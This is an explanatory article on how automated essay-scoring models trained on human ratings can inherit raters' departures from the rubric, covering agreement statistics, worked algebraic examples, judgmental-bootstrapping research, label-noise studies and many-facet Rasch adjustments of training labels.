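# Whether scoring models trained on human ratings inherit raters' departures from the rubric, and how to audit the labels

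## Human ratings as training labels

Automated scoring uses computer programs to score work that has no single correct answer, such as essays, spoken replies or recorded lessons. To build most of these programs, a developer collects responses that human raters have already scored and fits a statistical model to match those scores as closely as possible. The model then scores new responses, alone or alongside human raters. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), a technical report on the reading and writing tests in the state's schools, covers 9.7 million written answers, and an automated engine alone scored about 72% of them.

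A scoring model trained on human ratings learns to predict the number a rater entered, but the rater may not have reached that number by applying the rubric. Raters get tired, some are strict, and many may rely on the same quick impression. A model fitted to their scores could reproduce these departures from the rubric along with the judgments the test's designers wanted.

The construct is the quality that a score should measure, such as writing ability. The rubric is the written criteria for awarding each score. A training label is the human score that a model learns to reproduce. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

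### From rubric to label

An essay's label depends on the rubric and how it is worded. The Texas essay rubric has two dimensions, Ideas (0 to 3 points) and Conventions (0 to 2). Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a rubric whose top level required a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The revised version required the relevant concept and two supporting details. Small wording changes of this type improved agreement between raters by up to 30%.

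Next, experts pick sample essays to illustrate each score point. In *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, a guide from the testing organization ETS, McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021) advise that several content experts agree on each sample's score, since in practice the samples will define the rubric for raters.

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes an American scoring operation that employed 1,329 raters in spring 2017. The raters studied the rubric and sample responses, scored practice sets with feedback, and qualified by matching experts' scores on 70% of a set of ten responses. They had two attempts, and missing any score by two points meant failing the set. The article cites earlier studies that found such short exams rather unreliable. During live scoring, 5% of the responses were ones that experts had already scored,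 mixed in without notice, and a second rater independently scored 15%. On the expert-scored responses, raters differed from the experts by 0.15 points on average. These were short answers scored from 0 to 2, so the figure doesn't carry over to full essays.

Suppose two human readers independently score a Texas seventh-grader's essay, and one gives it 2 for Ideas while the other gives it 3. The scores are adjacent, so they stand, and the student's Ideas score is their sum, 5 out of 6. If the readers had given it 1 and 3, the essay would have gone to adjudication, in which an expert reads the essay and the expert's score, doubled, replaces theirs.

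The label may differ from the score the student receives. For each dimension of the essay, the Texas contractor fits one model to the first readers' scores and another to the second readers', then combines the two models' outputs to predict the sum of the two readers' scores. For short answers, it fits both models to the final score, after an expert has settled any disagreement. It uses 70% of the scored responses to fit the models, 15% for the combining step, and the remaining 15% to test the result.

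Fitting a scoring model means finding the settings that bring its predictions closest to the labels. Some engines first compute features of the text, such as error counts and measures of vocabulary, and then weight them. Others fine-tune a pretrained language model directly on the text. Engineers may choose features with the construct in mind, but the weights come from the labels. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* notes that these engines typically do not compare a response with the rubric.

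### Raters, rubric and construct

A human rating can misrepresent the construct because the rater departs from the rubric or because the rubric misses the construct. McCaffrey and colleagues reproduce a list, by the measurement researchers Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang, of the evidence developers need before treating human ratings as a target. The list has separate entries for whether the rubric fully captures the construct and whether the raters' process follows the rubric.

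The Texas rubric shows why the entries are separate. Under its rules, an essay that scores 0 for Ideas also scores 0 for Conventions, so a student whose essay has no discernible organization gets no credit for clean grammar and spelling. Raters who enter that 0 are following the rubric exactly, but the score is a poor measure of the student's command of conventions, and a model trained on it will learn the rule. If the rubric had no such rule and raters marked Conventions down anyway because the argument was weak, the labels could look identical, but the remedy would be better rater training rather than a new rubric.

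The reworded rubric asks raters to count two details, which is easier than judging thoroughness, so they stray from it less. If thoroughness was part of what the item should measure, the new wording may also have raised agreement while making the scores less valid. The Center for Assessment says validity did not suffer in that case, but the agreement figures alone could not establish this.

### Kinds of departure

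A departure is any systematic difference between how raters scored and how the rubric says to score. The main kinds, with invented examples, are these:

- Severity is a tendency to score lower than others do for the same work. One rater gives 2 to essays that colleagues score 3.
- Centrality is a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. On a six-point scale, a cautious rater enters almost nothing but 3s and 4s.
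- Halo is the spread of one overall impression into scores for separate criteria. A moving story gets full marks for punctuation despite its comma errors.
- Drift is a change over time in how raters apply the rubric. An essay that would have earned 3 on Monday earns 4 on Friday.
- A shortcut is an easily seen feature that stands in for the criteria. A rater sees two full pages and scores the essay up before reading closely.
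- Some raters answer a different question from the one set. Asked how well a student supports a claim, they score whether they agree with it.

Severity often differs from rater to rater, and statisticians can estimate it with the many-facet Rasch model, which places the quality of the work and each rater's severity on one scale. But most of a rater pool can also share the same departure from the rubric, and centrality may be an example. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found that both human raters and large language models clustered their scores around their own averages when rating English essays by graduate students writing in a second language. The raters may have been cautious, or the essays may have been similar in quality, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

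### Quadratic weighted kappa

Agreement is how closely two sets of scores match, and the usual statistic for it is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the match that chance would produce, and it counts a disagreement by the square of its size. Take ten invented essays on a scale of 1 to 4:

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
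| Rater A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 25 |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 27 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The observed disagreement is 4. The chance disagreement is calculated by pairing every score that A gave with every score that B gave. The average squared difference over those 100 pairs is 1.9, or 19 for ten essays. QWK is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the chance disagreement, which here is 1 − 4/19, or 0.79. *Get It Scored Using AutoSAS* (2020) gives the full formula. One two-point disagreement would add 4 to the observed total, as much as all four one-point disagreements in the table combined.

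Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, approximates QWK as the correlation between the two sets of scores multiplied by a factor that drops below 1 when their averages or spreads differ. For raters A and B, that gives 0.81 × 0.97. If another rater scored every essay one point lower than A, on a scale extended down to 0, their correlation with A would be 1 but their QWK would be only 0.68. QWK therefore reflects a rater's severity only if the other rater isn't equally severe. It can also be misleadingly high or low when most scores fall in one or two categories, because the agreement expected by chance shifts.

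### Acceptance thresholds and later additions

How much agreement is enough? Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed limits that the industry still uses. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, restate them:

- QWK or correlation between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
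- Machine–human QWK should fall less than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans.
- The average machine score should lie within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

The limit was set at 0.70 because squaring a correlation of that size gives about 0.5, meaning the model accounts for about half the variance in human scores. This limit is modest, but it has lasted. Texas applied versions of all three limits in 2024, and *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) still describes values above 0.70 as generally acceptable in operational scoring.

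The 2012 framework by Williamson and colleagues treated agreement with human ratings as one of five kinds of evidence. The others were the engine's fit with the purpose of the test, how its scores relate to independent measures, how well they generalize across tasks and test forms, and the consequences for test takers and subgroups. In practice, McCaffrey and colleagues write, the match with human ratings "is often the only evidence provided".

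Noisy labels lower QWK even when the model is good. Later work addresses this with the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), which compares the machine score with a "true score", the average that a response would get from all possible trained raters. PRMSE equals 1 − E[(M − T)²]/var(T), where M is the machine score and T the true score. The choice of statistic can change the conclusion about a model. Casabianca and colleagues mention an item with a QWK of 0.86 and a PRMSE of only 0.25. Uto instead calculates the highest QWK that noisy labels allow. In one simulation on a 0 to 10 scale, two raters with independent random errors had a QWK of only 0.68 with each other, while error-free scores had a QWK of 0.89 with the raters' average.

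Other checks test the model without human rescoring. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* (Debelak and Ziegler, 2026) proposes scoring two halves of an essay separately to see whether the results match. It also suggests adding ten random typos, which should barely change a score for overall quality, and then fifty, which should lower it. In a trial of these methods on a small language model trained on a public set of scored essays, split-half consistency ranged from 0.77 to 0.92, but the gap between machine and human scores varied with the essay topic.

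A large language model can score an essay from a prompt, without features that an engineer designed and can inspect. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) compare the validity evidence needed for human scoring, feature-based engines and generative models. They call for the most evidence for generative models, which are less transparent and may score the same response differently on two occasions. They still include comparison with human ratings, so the quality of those ratings matters for generative scoring too.

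### What agreement leaves open

Nearly all of these checks, even with the refinements, take human scores as the standard. The true score in PRMSE is the average score trained raters would give, which may differ from the score the rubric warrants. Uto assumes that raters' errors average zero and are unrelated across raters. Debelak and Ziegler's worked example defines writing quality as the pooled judgment of human raters, so any habit those raters share becomes part of the definition.

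McCaffrey and colleagues concede in a footnote that if all raters make the same error, their scores don't differ. Nesbitt and Quesen argue in *Machines Imitating Humans* that comparing an engine with its human scorers is not an adequate test of fairness when the scorers are biased. Scoring operations do have an outside check, because they plant expert-scored responses among the live ones, but this can catch only errors that the experts avoid and that raters happen to make on the planted responses.

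Raters A and B agree at 0.79, well above the usual threshold. They could have reached that figure by applying the rubric carefully or by both rewarding length. Agreement is calculated only from their scores, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether both raters followed the rubric.

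## Which rater errors a model learns and which average out

Agreement cannot show whether raters followed the rubric, but some simple algebra shows what a model will do with each kind of error they might have made. The label that rater r gives to essay x is a sum of four parts:

label = q(x) + s(x) + d_r(x) + e

The first part, q(x), is the essay's quality as the rubric defines it. The shared departure, s(x), is one that nearly all raters make, such as giving extra credit for length. The rater's own departure, d_r(x), covers severity and personal tastes. Random error, e, comes from something unrelated to the essay, such as a lapse of attention, and would differ if the same rater scored the essay on another day.

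Developers commonly fit a scoring model by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the labels. Suppose four raters give one essay 2, 3, 3 and 4. The model can output only one number for that text, and the mean, 3, has the smallest total squared error. The same holds for any group of essays that the model cannot tell apart. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the prediction therefore approaches the expected label given the text:

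E[label | x] = q(x) + s(x) + average of d_r(x)

The average covers all the raters who might have scored that essay. Random error drops out because its mean is zero, but a departure from the rubric that all the raters share remains in full. Individual raters' departures affect the prediction only through their average across the pool. If half the raters score one point too low and essays go to raters at random, every prediction is half a point too low. If equal numbers of raters penalize and reward length by the same amount, the two effects cancel.

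Random error does not fully average out at the ends of a scale. When an essay deserves the top score, a rater can only err by scoring it too low, so its expected label is slightly below the top score, and the model learns this downward bias too.

### A worked example

Let essay quality q and length l be uncorrelated, each with variance 1. In real essays the two tend to rise together, but assuming they don't simplifies the arithmetic. Every rater gives the score q + 0.5l + e, where e is random error with variance 0.5.

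The variance of a label is then 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. Two raters share q and 0.5l, so their labels have a covariance of 1.25 and a correlation of 1.25/1.75, or 0.71. If both ignored length, the correlation would be 1/1.5, or 0.67. Counting length therefore raises the raters' agreement with each other while lowering each rater's correlation with quality from 1/√1.5, or 0.82, to 1/√1.75, or 0.76.

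An ideal model, with unlimited data and full access to both q and l, outputs q + 0.5l.

| Correlation between | Raters ignore length | Raters reward length |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| One rater and quality | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Ideal model and one rater | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Ideal model and quality | 1.00 | 0.89 |

When raters reward length, the model agrees with a rater better than a second rater does, and it tracks quality better than the rater whose scores it learned from. But its correlation with quality cannot exceed 0.89, however many essays the developer adds. Averaging more raters has the same limit. The average of two raters correlates with quality at 0.82, and the average of ten at 0.88. PRMSE would still be a perfect 1, because it compares the model's scores with the average of all possible raters, which is also q + 0.5l.

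If half the raters instead add 0.5l and the other half subtract it, agreement between two randomly chosen raters drops from 0.71 to 1/1.75, or 0.57. But the expected label is now exactly q, so the ideal model correlates with quality at 1. A developer who chose the pool with higher agreement would therefore get the worse model.

The ideal model also unrealistically captures quality as fully as length. A program can count words exactly, but the strength of an argument is harder to extract from a text. Suppose a model captures length perfectly but only half the variance in quality. Length then makes up a third of the variance in its scores, compared with a fifth for the ideal model, and its correlation with quality is 0.58, well below the single rater's 0.76. To match the rater, it would have to capture about 76% of the variance in quality. Whether a model improves on its raters therefore depends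 on how much of their random error it removes and how much of their judgment of quality it fails to capture.

### Models that beat their judges

Decades of psychology research give good reason to think that models are usually more accurate than the raters they learn from. In "bootstrapping" (unrelated to the statistical resampling method), a researcher fits a simple formula to an expert's judgments, without using the true outcomes, and then uses the formula in place of the expert.

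Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used personality-questionnaire results from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every patient's profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg regressed the ratings on the questionnaire's 11 scale scores to get a formula that imitated that psychologist. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, and the typical formula's at 0.31. The gain was small but consistent, as 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg built the formulas from only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. Clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scales,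 so the task did not obviously favor a weighted sum.

Later meta-analyses also found that the formulas outperformed the judges. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks (249 in the abstract of the version published in 2008) and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, the judges' correlation with the true outcome was 0.55, compared with an estimated 0.64 for the formulas. The formulas' advantage was larger where the outcome was more predictable and the judges less consistent, which is consistent with Camerer (1981). Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) concluded from another meta-analysis that formulas outperform both novices and experts, and that earlier estimates had understated the formulas' success.

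Goldberg's explanation is that people get bored, tired and distracted, so they judge the same case differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same case the same answer. This is a strong argument when applied to essay scoring. If raters' main fault is inconsistency, training a model on their scores corrects it without better labels. And a testing program's alternative to the model is the raters it can hire, who are also imperfect.

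The same research tradition has an equation that shows where the repair stops. Leaving out a small term for nonlinear judgment, a judge's correlation with the outcome is

accuracy = G × R_e × R_s

R_s is how closely the rater's ratings follow the rater's own formula, and R_e is how well the best possible formula predicts the outcome. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it falls when the rater weights the evidence wrongly. Replacing the rater with a model that applies the rater's formula raises R_s to 1 and doesn't change G. In the worked example, R_e is 1, R_s is 0.85 and G is 0.89. The rater's accuracy is the product of the three, 0.76. The model's accuracy is 0.89, the same as G, because its R_s and R_e are both 1. The model is more accurate than the rater because it drops the random error, but its accuracy is below 1 because it still rewards length.

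Karelaia and Hogarth's averages are consistent with both effects. Replacing judges with formulas that imitate them removes the judges' inconsistency and raises accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64. That closes less than half of the gap to 0.79, the average accuracy of the best formula for each task. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the 0.64 from the equation and did not test the formulas on new cases, which they note would be the proper test.

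Goldberg also averaged the 29 psychologists into one composite judge, which provides an even more direct check. The composite reached 0.35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical formula, and a formula fitted to it did no better (0.33). Averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency, raising R_s from 0.77 to 0.89. But G rose only from 0.68 to 0.72, and the best formula would have reached 0.46, so most of the misweighting was common to the group. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's (1965) warning that if judges share misconceptions about the evidence, a model of them will use a poor strategy too.

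An old study of corn shows how a formula can learn an error that experts share. *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, a review of using formulas to reproduce experts' judgments, describes how Hughes asked experts to judge 500 ears of corn. Their ratings largely matched, and a formula for the typical expert reproduced them closely, but its correlation with the actual yield was small. The experts had put too much weight on ear length. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts themselves were, so the formula may still have been more accurate than they were.

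Dawes (1972) reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even linear formulas with random weights outperformed real judges, and Karelaia and Hogarth cite Dawes and Corrigan (1974) for the view that equal weights are generally a good default. A fitted formula that outperforms the judge is therefore poor evidence that it has absorbed the expert's knowledge. Researchers could make these measurements because their tasks had a true outcome, and Karelaia and Hogarth excluded any study without one. Essay scoring usually has no true outcome, so a developer can estimate how inconsistent the raters are but not the size of G.

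### When a departure reaches the model

A model can learn raters' departures from the rubric only if it can predict them from its inputs. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, state this as a formula for labels that favor one group over another. The bias a model picks up from such labels equals the size of the favoritism multiplied by how strongly the inputs reveal group membership, so the model picks up none if the inputs reveal nothing about the group.

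They tested the formula on 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They added a random amount averaging b points to each man's score and subtracted a similar random amount from each woman's, with b as high as 2.5. They left gender out of the model's inputs, which were some structured data and text embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a document. Gender could still be predicted almost perfectly from the embeddings. Rewriting an application to look male instead of female raised the estimated probability that a man had written it by 0.91. By the formula, the model should learn 91% of the favoritism, or about 4.5 points of the largest gap of 5, and the measured bias broadly followed this prediction.

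Auditors can't conclude that labels are biased just because the model trained on them is. When Isley and colleagues trained their model on the officers' unaltered scores, it favored women by an estimated 0.64 points, with a wide margin of error. They suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant information that correlated with gender, and that the model used gender as a stand-in for it.

Length easily meets the condition, since any model that reads the whole essay can in effect measure it, but a rater's bad mood doesn't, because nothing in the text reflects it. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that hiding a feature from the model can improve predictions of the true outcome. Their rule is to exclude a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it correlates positively with the label and negatively with the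 true outcome, or the reverse. The rule doesn't cover a feature that raters merely overweight. A developer also can't remove length from a text that a language model reads in full, though they can drop a word count from a list of engineered features.

For a model to learn a departure, the departure must also remain after averaging across raters. One that most raters share will remain, and so will a minority habit, in diluted form. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example involving people who compare pairs of chatbot replies under stressful conditions. If 20% of the judgments come from raters whose probability of preferring a certain kind of reply has shifted by 0.15, the overall probability shifts by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, and more data from the same pool will not shrink that shift. Correlation between raters makes random errors average out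 far more slowly. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the pool provides only as much information as about 48 independent raters, while the shift stays at 0.03. These values are invented for illustration, and nobody has yet measured such a shift in real preference data.

A model can learn an error in full even if only a few raters make it, when essays are not assigned to raters at random. Suppose half the raters are severe by one point. Under random assignment, the model scores every essay half a point low, which changes no one's rank. But if the severe raters score all the essays on one topic and the other raters score all the essays on a second topic, the model can recognize the topic from the text. It will then score the first topic a full point low and the second correctly, treating the raters' severity as a property of the essays.

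### Patterned errors in neural networks

Large neural networks may not satisfy the algebra's assumption that a model averages over similar cases. Given enough training, they can memorize individual labels, including random errors. A common defense is to stop training early, which works when the network learns the correct labels first. In experiments with images, *Generation and Analysis of Feature-Dependent Pseudo Noise for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that when the wrong labels were random, a network fitted the correct examples first and reached its best test accuracy early in training. When the labels were wrong because of a visible resemblance between images, the network fitted correct and incorrect examples alike from the start, so stopping early does little to keep it from learning errors of that kind.

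Systematic errors also do more harm per error than random ones. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reports that errors tied to features of the data lowered accuracy significantly, even at rates well below those at which uniformly random errors become a problem. The theory is less developed. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) gives an exact account of the two stages of learning that make early stopping work, but only for random errors in a small two-layer network. It leaves errors that depend on the example, such as those of raters who reward length, for future research.

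Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest recent experiment, in *From Constitutions to Control*, on reward models, which score a chatbot's replies so that developers can train it toward the high-scoring ones. Each reply recommended either an occupation held mostly by women or one held mostly by men to a person. The starting labels recorded which of two replies a language model preferred. They then flipped the preferences that went against gender stereotypes, with a probability raised in steps from 0 to 1. They used the altered labels to train neural reward models, which read the text directly, and a simpler model that adds up weighted scores on separate rubric criteria.

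Chatbots trained with the neural reward models gave more stereotyped job advice as the share of flipped labels rose, and the bias carried over to movie recommendations, which the altered labels didn't cover. The advice changed little with the rubric-based model. One of its criteria measures whether a reply treats people differently by gender, but none measures which gender benefits, so the model had almost no input from which to predict the stereotype. Isley and colleagues' condition therefore applies here too, although the system is different and the training objective isn't squared error. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the rubric-based model was trained on half as many altered pairs and also on unaltered rankings from three other tasks. These differences may account for some of its resistance.

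Random error can also do some harm in practice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on human preferences with a random share of the labels swapped. Swapping between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the model, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies. With half of the labels swapped, the correlation between score and length was 0.39, up from 0.16 with clean labels, even though the data no longer contained any information about which reply was better. This can happen without any rater rewarding length. The algebra describes what a model approaches as the amount of data grows, but a real network trained on noisy labels may rely on length well before then.

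A model filters out patterned errors that it cannot represent. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compared errors that a strong model could easily imitate with random ones, and concluded that the structure of the mistakes matters a great deal in addition to their number. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) state this precisely for squared error and a class of linear models. In one of their examples, two sets of labelers have the same average squared error, 5, but the model trained on one set ends with an error of 3 and the model trained on the other with an error of 6. The difference depends only on whether the largest errors fall within what the model can represent. Training on a more accurate set of raters therefore does not always produce a better model.

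Li and Cai also explain why no amount of unlabeled text or disagreement between raters will reveal a departure from the rubric that all the raters share. Adding any pattern to the true quality and subtracting it from every rater's error leaves all the labels unchanged. If the pattern in the worked example is 0.5l, raters who wrongly reward length produce exactly the same labels as careful raters applying a rubric on which length counts. Comparing raters exposes only the errors on which they differ. To separate the two cases, a developer needs some labels from outside the pool that are free of the shared error, though perhaps not many. In Li and Cai's theory, the number of clean labels needed to decide how much to trust each of several label sources grows with the number of sources, not with the size of the model.

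## Severe, cautious and drifting raters in essay scoring

Raters who score the same essays usually differ in severity, in how much of the scale they use and in how their standards change over time. A developer can measure these differences by comparing the raters, and then remove at least part of them from the training labels. A scoring engine may learn any differences that remain.

Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, used ratings from a large-scale writing assessment to examine how severity and centrality in the training ratings affected a scoring engine's scores. They concluded that the engine's scores "may replicate these effects". The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

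The same result follows from the algebra of expected labels. Severity lowers the average score and centrality narrows the spread (Jin and Eckes, 2022). Suppose that on a scale of 1 to 6 every rater moves each score halfway toward the middle, 3.5. An essay that deserves 6 then gets 4.75 on average, one that deserves 1 gets 2.25, and the engine learns this narrower range. Its scores could still correlate perfectly with the scores the rubric warrants, but by Uto's approximation its QWK with them would be only 0.8, while its QWK with the raters' own expected scores could be 1. However, a shortage of top scores from an engine doesn't prove that the raters were cautious, because an engine that minimizes squared error also pulls its scores toward the average when it can't predict an essay's score well.

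*Impact of Rater Bias on Essay Grade Population Invariance* (Iverson, 2017) simulated the rating process behind a training sample, varying the number of available raters, the number who contributed to each score and the bias of each rater. The amount of bias did not directly influence how well the sample recovered the simulated writers' abilities, but the sampling design did. Two designs with equal allocation did better than simple random sampling.

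If the simulated biases were spread around zero, they would largely cancel across raters, which would explain Iverson's reassuring result. But Iverson also compared two statistical models of rater bias and found that they added very different amounts of error to the scores, so the result depends on the kind of bias raters have. Iverson measured how well ability could be recovered from a sample of ratings, whereas Wind and colleagues examined the scores a scoring engine produced.

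Rater errors that cancel out in training can still do a lot of harm to an individual student, whose essay only one or two people may read. Wind (2018), in *Examining the Impacts of Rater Effects in Performance Assessments*, found that severity, centrality and misfit (scores that a statistical model of the rater can't account for) substantially changed students' estimated achievement and the categories they were placed in.

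### Removing suspect labels

In *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018) tried to find and remove individual bad labels. They used 1,840 essays by Brazilian high-school students. A single rater scored each essay on five aspects, such as argumentation and command of formal Portuguese, and wrote a comment to justify the score.

Each essay had only one rater's score, so Amorim and colleagues had no second score to compare it with and used the raters' comments instead. A linguist compiled five lists of expressions that signal a rater's subjectivity, including sentiment words, intensifiers and hedges. The researchers measured how close each comment's wording was to each list, giving every comment a profile of five numbers. They then grouped the essays by the gap between an engine's score and the rater's, calculated a typical profile for each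 group, and removed the training essays whose comments were furthest from their group's profile.

They tested the retrained engines on held-out essays with ordinary ratings. They also tested them on 50 essays that three linguists, with PhD-level training and unlimited time, had scored. For a small neural network, the most accurate of their five engines, the QWK was as follows:

| Training essays removed | QWK with ordinary ratings | QWK with expert ratings |
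|---|---|---|
| None | 0.446 | 0.521 |
| 10% | 0.393 | 0.544 |
| 20% | 0.393 | 0.562 |
| 30% | 0.386 | 0.571 |
| 40% | 0.384 | 0.569 |
| 50% | 0.382 | 0.560 |

Cleaning lowered the engine's agreement with the ordinary ratings but raised its agreement with the experts, which was highest at 30%. The other four engines showed the same pattern. A developer who had only held-out labels from the same raters would have abandoned a method that brought the engine closer to expert judgment. Even before any cleaning (first row), the engine agreed better with the experts than with the kind of rater it had learned from. This would be expected if training averages out random error and the experts make less of it.

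The test set had only fifty essays, and Amorim and colleagues chose ones on which the three experts gave similar scores, so these were probably clearer cases than most. Dropping training essays with unusual comments might help on clear cases whether or not the ratings were biased. A rater can also write an emotional comment but give a fair score.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Where several raters score some of the same essays, their scores are a more direct guide to rater effects than their comments. The standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. It gives the odds that a rater will choose one score over the score just below it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) states it compactly, and with the subscripts for person, item and rater left out it reads:

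log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − λ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k. On the right, θ is the quality of the work, or the ability of the person who produced it, δ is the difficulty of the task or criterion, and λ is the rater's severity. The threshold τ_k is the extra difficulty of getting from score k−1 to score k, since the step from 5 to 6 may be harder than the step from 2 to 3. All four are on the same log-odds scale.

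Suppose an essay has θ = 1 on a task of average difficulty (δ = 0), and the threshold between 2 and 3 is also 0. For a rater of average severity (λ = 0), the log-odds of a 3 over a 2 are 1, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, so a rater choosing between those two scores gives the 3 about 73% of the time. For a severe rater with λ = 1, the log-odds are 0, and the same essay gets the 3 only half the time. An essay would need θ = 2 to have a 73% chance with the severe rater.

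In practice nobody knows θ or λ in advance. Software looks for the values that best account for all the scores together, and for that it needs raters whose essays overlap. Here are two invented raters on a scale of 1 to 6:

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Rater B | – | – | – | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

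On essays 4 to 6, which both raters read, B scores a full point lower than A every time. Without those shared essays, the two would look equally severe, because A averages 3.0 on essays 1 to 3 and B averages 3.0 on essays 7 to 9. If B is just as strict on essays 7 to 9, A would have given them 4, 5 and 3. Essay 7 is then about a point better than essay 1, though both are labeled 3, and an engine trained on the raw labels would learn to score them the same. To put all nine essays on one scale, an analyst could subtract half a point from A's scores and add half a point to B's. The Rasch model makes a similar correction in log-odds, so a given difference in severity changes the expected score less near the ends of the scale.

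The overlap can be indirect. If B also shares some essays with a rater C, the model can compare A with C even though they never read the same essay. If two groups of raters share nothing, the model can't distinguish a strict group from one with weak essays. Uto and Aramaki (2024), in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, explain that separate groups normally need raters or examinees in common, unless one can assume that the groups are alike on average, as random assignment would make them.

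Uto and Aramaki propose using a scoring engine to link groups that don't overlap. They train it on the first group's essays and model-adjusted scores, have it predict the ability of the second group's writers, and use those predictions to align the two scales. This was about as accurate as linking through a small number of shared examinees. However, the engine also learns whatever the first group's raters had in common, including any habit of rewarding length, and that could affect the second group's scale.

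The basic model gives all raters the same thresholds, so it captures severity but not centrality. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses a version with separate thresholds for each rater. A cautious rater seldom gives the lowest or highest score, so that rater's thresholds are far apart, and their standard deviation measures centrality. Uto and Aramaki describe a further extension that multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation by a consistency value for each rater. When this value is close to zero, the rater's scores hardly depend on the quality of the essay. Other families of models include hierarchical rater models.

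### Training and ranking with adjusted scores

Uto and Okano (2021), in *Learning Automated Essay Scoring Models Using Item-Response-Theory-Based Scores*, first use an item response theory model to estimate each essay's quality, taking the raters' characteristics into account. They then train the scoring engine to predict that estimate instead of the raw score. Since only the labels change, the method works with almost any engine.

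To test the approach, Uto and Okano hired 38 people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to score 1,805 school essays on one topic, with four people scoring each essay. They then drew one of the four scores at random for every essay, trained an engine on the result, and repeated this ten times. The engine's predictions changed with the draw, as would be expected if it were picking up raters' quirks, and they changed less when it learned from adjusted scores. This held for every type of engine they tried.

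The test shows that an essay's predicted score depends less on who rated the training essays. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the prediction is closer to the score the rubric warrants. The conditions were also rather favorable, because Uto and Okano estimated the raters' characteristics from all four scores per essay before discarding three of them. A program that pays for one score per essay doesn't have the other three.

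Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish apply the method to ratings of AI output. OpenAI collected the ratings in 2020 to compare 19 sources of news summaries. Most of the sources were language models, but one was a set of human-written summaries and another was the first three sentences of each article. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 articles for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

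At least two raters scored each of 371 summaries. QWK between raters ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These values are poor, but kappa understates the agreement because the raters gave so many 7s. On accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time. In the Rasch analysis, three raters were mostly severe and three were consistently lenient. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

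Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking. By raw averages, the best language model was T5, followed by another model trained, like T5, on example summaries, and then by one trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above T5 and even above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that the raters who scored the new top model included severe ones and Rater 10, so its raw average had understated its quality.

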